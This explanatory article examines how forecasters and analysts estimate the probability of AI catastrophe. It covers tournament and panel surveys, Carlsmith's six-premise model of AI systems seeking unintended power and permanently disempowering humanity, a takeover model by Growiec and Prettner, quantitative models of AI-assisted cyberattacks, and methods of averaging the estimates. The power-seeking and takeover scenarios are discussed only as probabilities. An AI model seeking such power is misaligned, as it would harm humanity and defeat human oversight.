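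In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who were better at predicting other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This pattern could arise even if the participants most worried about AI are right, because people tend to assume that others think somewhat as they do. Karger and colleagues found that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. If most participants give low estimates and a few give very high ones, the worried few will be furthest from the median and will tend to guess it badly. The result would be more persuasive evidence of low risk if skill at guessing opinions also predicted accuracy about events decades away, which nobody has yet been able to test. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion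 Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

### Asking the same people again

A tournament's forecasts start to go out of date once it ends. The Forecasting Research Institute set up LEAP in June 2025 as a standing panel that answers new questions every month, and plans to continue it through 2028. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that they chose 339 experts of the kind policymakers would consult. The group consists of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, about three times as long as AI Impacts' participants, and wrote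 explanations of their forecasts.

For many quantities, panellists give a range as well as a best guess. For example, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030. Each expert also gave a lower figure that they thought had a 75% chance of being exceeded, and the median of these was 9%. Murphy and colleagues use such ranges to separate individual experts' uncertainty from disagreement between experts. Across these questions, uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variation and disagreement for 51%.

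Because the panel stays together, the Forecasting Research Institute can also check how much its members' forecasts change. In summer 2025 it asked them how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using the journalist Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale". The scale counts credit cards as a technology of the decade (level 7), electricity as a technology of the century (level 8) and agriculture as a technology of the millennium (level 9). The institute repeated the question about nine months later. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

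One point on this scale is the difference between credit cards and electricity, yet about a quarter of the participants changed their answers by more than that. The averages moved much less because many of the individual changes cancelled out. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A panel's average can therefore be fairly steady even when many of its members' answers aren't, which is a reason to be careful with any one expert's number. AI also advanced a good deal in those nine months, so some of the changes were presumably reasonable responses to news. Repeating the question after two weeks would better show how much people's answers vary for no reason. The scale also measures only the size of AI's impact, so steady answers on it don't guarantee steady estimates of catastrophe.

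### When a share of votes became a probability

LEAP's best-known early result needed correcting. The panellists had read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write Pulitzer-worthy novels, compress years of research into days or weeks and develop new cures for cancer. No official statistic will show which scenario came true, so the institute planned to let the panel decide. It asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality.

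The average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. In the first version of the working paper, released on 10 November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported these as the chance that the world would most closely mirror each scenario. Readers objected that the panellists had predicted vote shares rather than probabilities, and the institute changed the wording that month. The paper now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario.

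The two readings can differ greatly. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both should answer 23%, so the answer alone doesn't show which belief an expert holds. Yet the first expert is sure that "rapid" will lose the vote, since at least one of the other two scenarios must get a larger share, while the second gives it a 23% chance of winning.

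The mistake also affects estimates of catastrophe. LEAP's experts later gave separate probabilities of an AI catastrophe under slow and rapid progress. A reader who wanted a single figure might weight each one by the probability of its scenario, but the predicted vote shares can't serve as those weights.

The institute avoided this confusion in the spring of 2026 by asking for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%, which is the probability of a definite event, although that event is still a majority opinion. The institute also defined AGI in detail, including how well it must perform against top professionals and how much it may cost to run, so future panellists have less room to disagree about what they are voting on.

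## Estimates calculated from models

An analyst who builds a model has to show the working, unlike forecasters on a panel, who can reach a probability in any way they like. The analyst divides the path to a catastrophe into steps, estimates each step and calculates the total, much as engineers have done for nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle. With AI, most of the inputs are still people's judgements, but a reader who doubts the total can find the step they disagree with, put in their own number and see how much the total changes.

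### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the chance that by 2070 AI systems will seek power nobody meant them to have and so permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. The report, which he wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power (such as research, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and can work out what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith sets out six premises that together lead to catastrophe and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

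| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
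| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

Premises 3 and 5 lower the total the most. On premise 3, Carlsmith expects a perfectly safe system to be very hard to build, but he is much less sure that it will be hard to build one that only has to behave safely in the situations it actually encounters. On premise 5, he points out that $1 trillion of damage (about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina) is still far from the end of human control, so people might recover.

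Carlsmith rounds the product to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Small increases in the probabilities of several premises can double the product. For example, it passes 10% if premises 1 and 4 go from 65% to 75%, premise 2 from 80% to 92%, and premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 46%.

Larger disagreements about the premises change the total much more. Someone who gives all six premises 90% gets a total of 53%, while someone who gives them all 50% gets 1.6%. These totals differ by a factor of 34, though neither person gave any single premise an extreme probability. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his own premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He adds that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

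### Do long chains give answers that are too low?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that people who multiply the probabilities of many steps tend to get an estimate that is too low. He calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". Carlsmith cites him and lists three ways a long chain of premises could mislead.

One problem with multiplying the probabilities of several steps is that people are reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Suppose an event is certain to happen, but an analyst never goes above 90% for any step. Dividing the event into six steps would give it a probability of at most 53%, and dividing it into ten would give at most 35%.

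People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. A catastrophe might need three steps, each with a 90% chance if AI is hard to control and a 10% chance if it is easy to control. If the two cases are equally likely, each step has a 50% chance on its own, and an analyst who multiplied the three figures would get 12.5%. But once the first step has happened, control is probably hard, which raises the chance of the second step to 82%. Once both have happened, the chance of the third is 89%. The correct probability of the catastrophe is therefore 36.5%, nearly three times the analyst's answer.

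The catastrophe could happen even if some of Carlsmith's premises are false. Researchers might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or a less sophisticated system than he describes might seek power. He therefore calls totals based on his premises "lower bounds" and says he would probably add a percentage point or two for routes he left out.

However, the 5% is a lower bound only if the six probabilities are right, and Carlsmith also has reasons to think they could be too high. His argument describes one very specific future, and he suspects that such stories usually turn out to be wrong. The people he talks to most about AI risk are also mostly worried about it. He tried to allow for both points in his numbers, but someone who gave them more weight could reach a much lower overall probability.

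Shortening the chain is only a partial answer. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. This is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent. Merging steps can also hide the fact that some events require many separate things to happen.

The choice of which outcome to divide into steps can matter even more than the number of steps. An analyst with no idea how likely each step is might give it a 50% chance. If catastrophe requires six such steps, its probability is 1.6%, but if survival requires six, the probability of catastrophe is 98.4%. People who think there are many separate routes to disaster therefore object to Carlsmith's structure as well as his numbers, and more careful estimates of his six probabilities would not settle that objection.

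### What happens when every step is uncertain

Carlsmith's main calculation uses a single number for each premise. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates (2022) argued that this hides something important when people are very unsure of the numbers. Bates, a health economist, surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, of whom 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. He based the questions on Carlsmith's premises, but assumed that AGI would be built, dropped the 2070 deadline and separated out cases in which people deliberately order an AI to do something catastrophic.

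Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% risk that an out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe. Bates then randomly picked one respondent's answer to each question, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The headline average of the 5,000 results was 1.6%. About half were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher.

Low totals are common because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% doesn't raise that total.

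For a smaller example, suppose there are only two premises, and the answer to each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four possible totals are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their mean is 25%, the same as the product of the average answers (50% × 50%). Sampling doesn't change the mean as long as the answers are drawn independently, but it shows how the totals are spread around the mean, and the median can be far lower.

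The same is true of the survey. The mean of the 5,000 totals was 9.65%, almost the same as the 9.74% that comes from multiplying the ordinary averages of the answers to each question. The 18.7% and the 1.6% both use the geometric mean of the odds, which some forecasters prefer for pooling people's estimates. Bates got 18.7% by applying it to each question before multiplying, and 1.6% by applying it to the totals afterwards. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore depends heavily on the choice of average.

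Critics replied that 1.6% is the wrong probability to use for decisions. Suppose a coin toss has decided whether an event has a 1% or a 49% chance of happening, and we don't know the result of the toss. The probability of the event is 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. A bet that wins $80 if the event happens and loses $20 if it doesn't would gain $5 on average, but someone who relied on the 9% would turn it down.

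Bates answered that the spread of the totals matters more than any average. Suppose houses in a neighbourhood have an average 10% chance of catching fire each year, but the chance is 50% for houses wired by an electrician called Smith and 1% for the rest. A homeowner there should try to find out who wired their house, because the two risks call for quite different precautions. Bates argues that we should likewise find out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world.

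The analogy would work if the survey had identified two kinds of world. Smith's houses differ from the others, but the survey's "worlds" are random combinations of different people's answers, so the differences between them reflect people's disagreement about the future.

This also weakens Bates's attempt to find the question that best separates safe worlds (with a risk below 3%) from dangerous ones (above 35%). The strongest candidate was whether a misbehaving AI could gain enough power to disempower humanity. But each world's risk is the product of its six answers, so a question whose answers range from very low to high will separate low-risk worlds from high-risk ones, whatever the truth about AI.

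Such a model can be used to find where people disagree. On the question about disempowering humanity, the average answer was 57.0% among all respondents and 75.9% among the self-described experts. Bates thinks this explains almost all of the difference between the two groups' totals, 18.7% and 29.6%. That seems too strong, since replacing only that answer with the experts' average raises the total for all respondents to 24.9%, which closes a little over half of the gap. It is still the biggest single source of the gap, which the totals alone would not have shown.

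The headline figure of 1.6% also depends heavily on which answers are included and how they are combined. Someone who is optimistic about one premise may well be optimistic about the others, and mixing different people's answers ignores that correlation. Bates concedes that the method is "incredibly brittle" when answers are correlated. Multiplying each respondent's own answers before taking the same kind of average gave about 2.3%, although missing answers may account for part of the change. When Bates removed extreme answers at a reader's suggestion, the headline figure rose to about 7%, so a few people who gave very low answers had evidently produced much of the original result.

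### Different futures with the same total

Growiec and Prettner, two economists, use a model with more than one route to catastrophe. In Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, the outcome depends on four probabilities:

- *p*₁ is the chance that transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within a chosen period.
- *p*₂ is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions.
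- *p*₃ is the chance that, after a takeover, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- *p*₄ is the chance that, if its goals are good at first, they later go wrong and it can't correct them.

The total probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is:

*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

The part before the plus sign covers AI whose goals are bad from the start, and the part after it covers AI whose goals go wrong later. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of the four probabilities, so they chose illustrative values that produce totals similar to those given by well-known people. The table shows what three of their combinations imply.

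| *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, *p*₄ | Transformative AI doesn't arrive | It arrives and people keep control | It takes over and people flourish | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 0% | 70% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0% | 20% | 64.8% | 15.2% |

People with these three views would all give a survey an estimate between 15% and 20%, so its organisers might report broad agreement. But one thinks transformative AI may well not arrive, another thinks people will probably keep control of it, and the third expects it to take over and treat people well. Different expectations can produce the same total because a single equation can't determine four unknown probabilities.

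They would also react differently to news. If transformative AI arrived, the person who gave 0.5 to everything would double their estimate to 37.5%, while the other two would keep theirs, because they had been certain it would arrive. If the AI then took over, the three estimates would become 75%, 65% and 19%. The highest would be almost four times the lowest, even though the three people had seemed to agree at first.

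Conditional questions, in which people assume that a particular step has happened, can reveal some of this in advance. Growiec and Prettner offer one combination (0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to match the 0.38% that the XPT's superforecasters gave for extinction from AI by 2100. It implies that the arrival of transformative AI would raise the estimate fivefold, to 1.9%. The superforecasters' own median rose only to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070. The comparison is rough because the two questions define the technology and the deadline differently, but it suggests that the superforecasters' doubts were less about whether such AI would arrive and more about whether it would be fatal.

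### Modelling cyberattacks step by step

An AI takeover has never happened, so Carlsmith, Bates, and Growiec and Prettner had no records to use for most of their steps. Cybercrime happens every day, so Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) had records to use when they built the nine models of AI-assisted attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model estimates the expected economic damage in dollars per year, so none needs a threshold for what counts as a catastrophe.

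The analysts first chose nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. The scenarios range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a leading state agency spying on another government. To limit the number, the analysts favoured attacks that had been common in the past and left out any that were unrealistic or in which they expected AI to make little difference. As a result, the nine scenarios can't show how often AI makes cyberattacks worse in general.

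They calculate the damage in each scenario by multiplying four factors:

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

In a made-up example, if 20 groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $100,000, the expected damage is $1 million a year. If AI increased all four factors by half, the damage would be about five times as high, so modest effects on each factor can multiply into a large one.

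To estimate an attack's chance of success, the analysts divide the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. These steps include getting into a network, gaining access to protected accounts and stealing data. An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so the analysts multiply the steps' conditional probabilities, as Carlsmith did. The objections to long chains apply here too.

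The analysts first estimated a baseline, the damage that attackers would cause without useful help from AI. They used statistics from security companies, police forces and government agencies, mostly from before criminals started using AI widely. A cybersecurity expert then reviewed each model.

The analysts next chose two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, as indicators of what AI systems can do. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking contests, and the analysts ranked them by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Neither directly tests skills such as tricking an employee into revealing a password, so for steps that rely on such skills, the analysts had to assume that better hacking performance was a rough guide.

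To link the benchmarks to the real world, experts then considered five tasks of increasing difficulty for each factor. For each task, they estimated what the factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to that level. Each expert made 50 estimates for a single scenario, and made each one twice, with a discussion in between. The analysts invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts worked on only one of the nine scenarios, in which fairly capable criminals attack small businesses with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until they pay.

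The analysts combined these quantities in a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which quantities depend on which others. In this one, the benchmark scores affect the four factors, and the factors determine the damage. The analysts then used Monte Carlo sampling, calculating the result many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and calculates the damage. Because all the values in a run come from the same person, an expert's pessimistic answers stay together, whereas Bates's method mixed answers from different people.

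In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated expected damage was higher for attackers with the best AI systems of October 2025 than for attackers without AI. The estimates were considerably higher still for an AI that could solve even the hardest tasks. In the models, AI did not consistently help amateurs more than professionals, or the reverse, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

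### Where the experts disagreed most

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, than about the chance that a step would succeed. Their estimates of quantities also spread further apart as the AI became more capable, but their probability estimates did not. Murray and colleagues note that this may partly be because probabilities, unlike quantities, can't exceed 100%.

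Disagreements about quantities have a large effect on the result. If one expert expects ten times as many attackers as another, and they agree about everything else, their damage estimates will differ by a factor of ten. A better hacking benchmark would probably not remove this disagreement, because how many people attack also depends on their motives, the likely profits and the risk of arrest.

The width of an expert's range did not reliably reflect how far their best guess was from the group's. Someone whose best guess differs greatly from everyone else's has some reason to give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, and the correlations ran from 0.08 (hardly at all) to 0.8 (closely), with a mean of 0.38. There were also signs of inattention. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was only a third of the baseline without it, and another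 expert gave the same answer for every level of AI capability in one set of questions.

### Language models in place of experts

Nine models require thousands of estimates, far more than a few busy experts can supply. Murray and colleagues therefore prompted a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, to make the estimates in the roles of five imaginary cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds.

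In the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were close to those of the nine real experts, differing by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences compounded when the analysts multiplied the factors, so in some cases the human estimates produced an increase in total damage more than ten times larger than the language model's did.

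The language model's estimates were also sometimes inconsistent. For some factors, it estimated that an AI able to solve a harder task would help attackers less than one that could solve only easier tasks, although the instructions specified that the first AI could solve those too. The human experts' estimates of total damage rose steadily with task difficulty, perhaps because the experts had seen all the tasks side by side. The five imaginary experts' estimates agreed more closely than the real experts' did, but the same language model produced all five sets, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

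The other eight scenarios have no human estimates to compare with the language model's, though one expert checked its answers for implausible values. Murray and colleagues warn that the resulting totals may be systematically too low, but this assumes that the human experts are closer to the truth, and nobody knows whether they are. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that there is little data on harm directly linked to AI for checking a risk model. It does suggest that reviewers look for a mistake if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage over the baseline and the real figures don't change.

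Murray and colleagues hope to apply the same method to biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control of AI, but the available evidence varies greatly between these subjects. The lack of biological attacks in recent years at least limits how high the baseline for biological weapons could be. There is no history of events similar to loss of control from which to estimate a baseline, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on human or AI judgement.

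Researchers can test a language model's judgement more directly by asking it to forecast events whose outcomes will soon be known. In 2024, Halawi and others found that language models could make reasonable forecasts, though not fully accurate or superhuman ones. Murray and colleagues cite this study in support of their approach, but it predates Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every later model, so it can't show how well current systems forecast.

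Suppose a panel of simulated experts did well on 100 questions that resolved within a few months on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. This would be good evidence that the panel could use base rates, weigh recent news and avoid overconfidence. That would be a reason to take the panel's estimate of next year's ransomware attacks seriously, because previous years offer many similar cases.

Even an excellent result would reveal little about very small probabilities. If the panel gave a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated events, and 1% was correct, there would be a 37% chance that none of them happened. If the correct figure was 0.1%, the chance of no events would be 90%. Seeing no events would therefore favour the lower figure by only about two and a half to one, although the two differ by a factor of ten.

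Forecasters who are accurate in the short run may not be accurate about catastrophes, since they can do well by predicting that most things will stay the same. A language model's training text may also include Carlsmith's report and many other published estimates. If the model gives a 5% chance of an AI takeover, it may have worked through the steps or repeated a published number.

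## Combining and presenting the estimates

A survey, panel or model usually produces many numbers, but most readers see only one. Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. A newspaper could report that their average estimate was 17.2%, that the middle expert said 5%, or that their combined estimate was 4.4%. All three reports would be correct, because each summarises the same five answers in a standard way.

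### Three ways to average five answers

The 17.2% is the ordinary mean, the sum of the *n* answers divided by *n*:

mean = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

The 5% is the median, the middle answer when we put them in order. (With an even number of answers, it is halfway between the middle two.)

The 4.4% is the geometric mean of the odds, which Bates used to summarise his simulated futures. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The analyst multiplies everyone's odds together, takes the *n*th root and turns the result back into a probability:

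*o*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ)

*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

combined probability = *O* / (1 + *O*)

The five experts' odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1.5. The fifth root of their product is 0.0457, which corresponds to a probability of 4.4%.

The three figures respond very differently when one expert changes their mind:

| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
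| None | 17.2% | 5% | 4.4% |
| The lowest answer falls from 0.1% to 0.0001% | 17.2% | 5% | 1.1% |
| The middle answer rises from 5% to 10% | 18.2% | 10% | 5.0% |
| The highest answer rises from 60% to 99% | 25.0% | 5% | 9.6% |

The expert who said 60% contributes 12 of the mean's 17.2 percentage points, while the lowest estimate barely affects the mean, whether it is one in a thousand or one in a million. A minority of high answers likewise explains how AI Impacts' 2023 survey could have a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%.

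The geometric mean of the odds is sensitive to very low and very high answers. If anyone answers exactly 0%, the mean falls to zero whatever the others answer. An analyst then has to drop the zeros or replace them with a small number, and the choice between 0.1% and 0.0001% changes the result fourfold.

### What each average assumes

In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out when different formulas correctly combine estimates from two sources. The mean is right when only one source applies and we don't know which, if we weight each estimate by the chance that its source is the one that applies. The geometric mean of the odds is right in some other cases, such as when both sources repeat the same evidence.

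Averaging the estimates is wrong when the sources have independent evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, gives the example of two experts who both start out giving a claim a 50% chance of being true. Each then finds separate evidence against it and moves to 25%. Someone who knew both pieces of evidence should go down to 10%. If the experts had started at 10% and separately moved up to 25%, the right answer would be 50%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of the odds would all give 25% in both cases.

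AI experts don't fit any of these cases neatly. They have read many of the same arguments, so their evidence isn't independent, but they disagree far too much to be repeating one another. They also don't share a starting probability from which an analyst could measure how far the evidence has shifted each expert's estimate.

The median doesn't require these assumptions if we use it only to describe opinion. Half of the panel gave estimates at least that high, and half gave estimates no higher. To use it as an estimate of the risk, we must also assume that the middle panelist's view is a good guide to that risk.

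### The dispute over which to use

Supporters of the geometric mean of the odds argue that very low answers carry information that the ordinary mean discards. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) makes this point about logarithmic pooling, another name for the method. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) note a further advantage in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*. If everyone agrees on how strongly new evidence bears on the question, the result is the same whether they revise their own estimates before the analyst combines them or the analyst revises the combined estimate. The ordinary mean lacks this property.

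Forecasts with known outcomes also provide some evidence. One comparison, on about 850 questions from Metaculus, used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The geometric mean of the odds scored 0.130, the median 0.134 and the mean 0.138. The differences are small, and most of the questions were about much more ordinary events than human extinction.

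For comparing scenarios, the strongest argument for the ordinary mean is that its results add up. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of the odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. The medians are 25% each and total 75%, while the means are one-third each and total 100%. An analyst can rescale the other figures, but the result for one event would then depend on whether the survey had also asked about the rest. Murphy and colleagues report means for LEAP's questions about slow, moderate and rapid progress so that the answers still add up to 100%.

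A reader of that essay objected with a lottery example. Nine people say a ticket has a 1-in-100-million chance of winning, and one says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket look like a bargain, whereas the geometric mean of the odds is about 1 in 20 million. Another reader replied with a case where the outlier is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine of them work from the sequence's length and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus, and says 1 in 10. The estimates are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the estimates can handle both correctly.

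Public disagreement about AI raises the same problem. A sceptic's 0.01% may reflect a careful argument or only a feeling that such disasters don't happen, and a worried researcher's 60% is just as hard to interpret. Anyone who chooses an averaging method without reading the reasons behind the estimates is guessing whether the outliers are well argued.

The forecasters' past errors could help with the choice. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, reports that taking the mean can improve calibration when the individual forecasts are overconfident. Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that averaging well-calibrated forecasts makes the combined forecast badly calibrated. Tammet and colleagues cite other studies that improved scores in forecasting tournaments by "extremizing", or moving the combined estimate further from 50%. One way is to raise the combined odds to a power greater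 than one. A power of 1.5 would change the five experts' 4.4% to 1.0%. That would be sensible if these experts' past estimates on similar questions had been too close to 50%, but nobody has a set of resolved questions about AI catastrophe to check this against.

An average can also be far from every expert's estimate. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of clinical trials, says that analysts often prefer linear pooling (the mean) for combining experts' probability distributions. When the distributions barely overlap, logarithmic pooling can put most of the weight between them, on values that few experts consider likely. Either method can have this problem when it combines single probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's "concerned" and "skeptical" groups gave estimates of 20% and 0.12%. With equal weights, the mean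 is 10% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%, and neither figure is close to either group's view. Publishing the two original numbers would be more informative.

### Three things called a range

Publishing a range helps only if readers know what it represents. It may show one person's uncertainty, the spread of estimates between people, or the precision of a panel's average.

LEAP's question about AI-assisted working hours in 2030 produced ranges of the first two kinds. Panellists gave low and high figures that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the truth, and the medians of these figures were 9% and 28%. The middle half of their best guesses ran from 9% to 30%. The two ranges are almost identical, but if all the panellists had given the same answers, the 9–28% range would have remained while the 9–30% range would have shrunk to a single point.

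The confidence interval around an average is usually much narrower than the spread of individual answers. In LEAP's predictions of the vote for "rapid" progress, the middle half of the answers ran from 10% to 30%, but the mean of 23% had a 95% confidence interval of only 22.1% to 23.7%. A reader who saw only the confidence interval might think the experts nearly agreed.

A confidence interval shows how much the average might change if the organisers drew another panel of the same size from the same population. For a simple random sample, it is roughly:

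mean ± 1.96 × *s* / √*n*

Here *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers vary, and *n* is the number of people. Suppose AI will assist with 40% of working hours, but experts' guesses average 20%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 100 experts, the interval is about 17% to 23%. With 10,000, it is 19.7% to 20.3%. The larger panel measures expert opinion more precisely, but its average is no closer to 40%.

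Each expert's error has two parts. One is individual, with some experts guessing too high and others too low, so these errors cancel out as the panel grows. The other is shared, perhaps because the experts all rely on the same out-of-date figures, and adding more of them doesn't reduce it. A narrower interval around a panel's average estimate of catastrophe therefore doesn't show whether the whole panel is too worried or too relaxed.

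### Splitting uncertainty from disagreement

Murphy and colleagues combine the first two kinds of range. They fit a probability curve to each expert's low, middle and high figures, and then merge the curves into a single distribution for the panel. For working hours in 2030, the middle half of this distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%, which is wider than either of the separate ranges. They then divide up its variance (the square of the standard deviation):

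total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

For example, suppose one expert's forecast has a mean of 10% and another's has a mean of 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each forecast then has a variance of 100. The two means are each 10 points from the overall mean of 20%, so the variance between them is also 100. The experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement would each account for half of the total variance.

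LEAP's overall figure of 49% for uncertainty was close to that. Publishing only the spread of best guesses would therefore leave out about half of the variation. Among members of the public, uncertainty about their own answers accounted for just 37%, so disagreement made up a larger share. The exact shares depend partly on the shape of the fitted curves, especially at the extremes, where the experts gave no figures.

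The split covers only questions about quantities, for which experts could give a range. For a yes-or-no event, each expert gives one probability. LEAP asked experts how likely it was that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of them said 30% or less, and a quarter said 81% or more. These answers show how much the experts disagreed, but not how firmly each of them held their view. Estimates of catastrophe have the same limitation, since a person who says 5% may have studied the question for years or picked the number on the spot.

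### Lists of p(doom)

Public lists of p(doom) put the estimates of well-known people in one column, as though everyone had answered the same question. Some of the entries refer to quite different things:

| Person | Listed figure | What it refers to | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky, former head of Open Philanthropy | 10–90% | The odds of an AI takeover that he would not call overconfident, if powerful AI arrives soon | August 2022 |
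| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | 20% | AI turning out "catastrophic" | July 2023 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Up to 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | September 2025 |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment lead at Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years | September 2026 |

Karnofsky said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds below 10% or above 90%, so his range is not his own estimate. Bengio based his figure on a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a greater than 50% chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity. His figure therefore includes deliberate misuse, which a forecast of AI takeover might not.

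The dates can mislead too. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave his estimate of 5–50% in a 2011 interview, but one list dates it to May 2025. People also revise their estimates. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, raised his from about 20% to over 80% in two years.

Averaging such a list could also count some opinions twice. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has given over 50% as his independent impression and 10–20% as his view all things considered. If the lower figure takes other experts' views into account, averaging it with their estimates counts those views again. The average also wouldn't represent any wider group, because the people on the list were included for being famous or outspoken. The lists are still useful for finding out who has said what, as long as the reader checks each number against the original remark.

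### What a usable report includes

To interpret an estimate, a reader needs seven things:

- the threshold, meaning the harm that counts
- the date by which it must happen
- any condition the forecasters had to assume
- the population, including how many people the organisers invited and how many answered
- the exact wording of the question
- the statistic, such as a mean or median
- the spread of the answers, with a label saying which kind of range it is

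A label such as "experts" doesn't describe the surveyed population well enough. In LEAP's first survey, 28% of the expert respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people the organisers had invited. Murphy and colleagues gave respondents with such ties less weight to match the invited group, and the overall results barely changed. Publishing both the imbalance and the check lets readers judge whether the sample skewed the results.

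A headline is too short to include all seven items. If it includes only one, that should be the threshold, because changing the threshold can change an estimate more than tenfold, as it did in LEAP.

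## Do the estimates tell one AI scenario from another?

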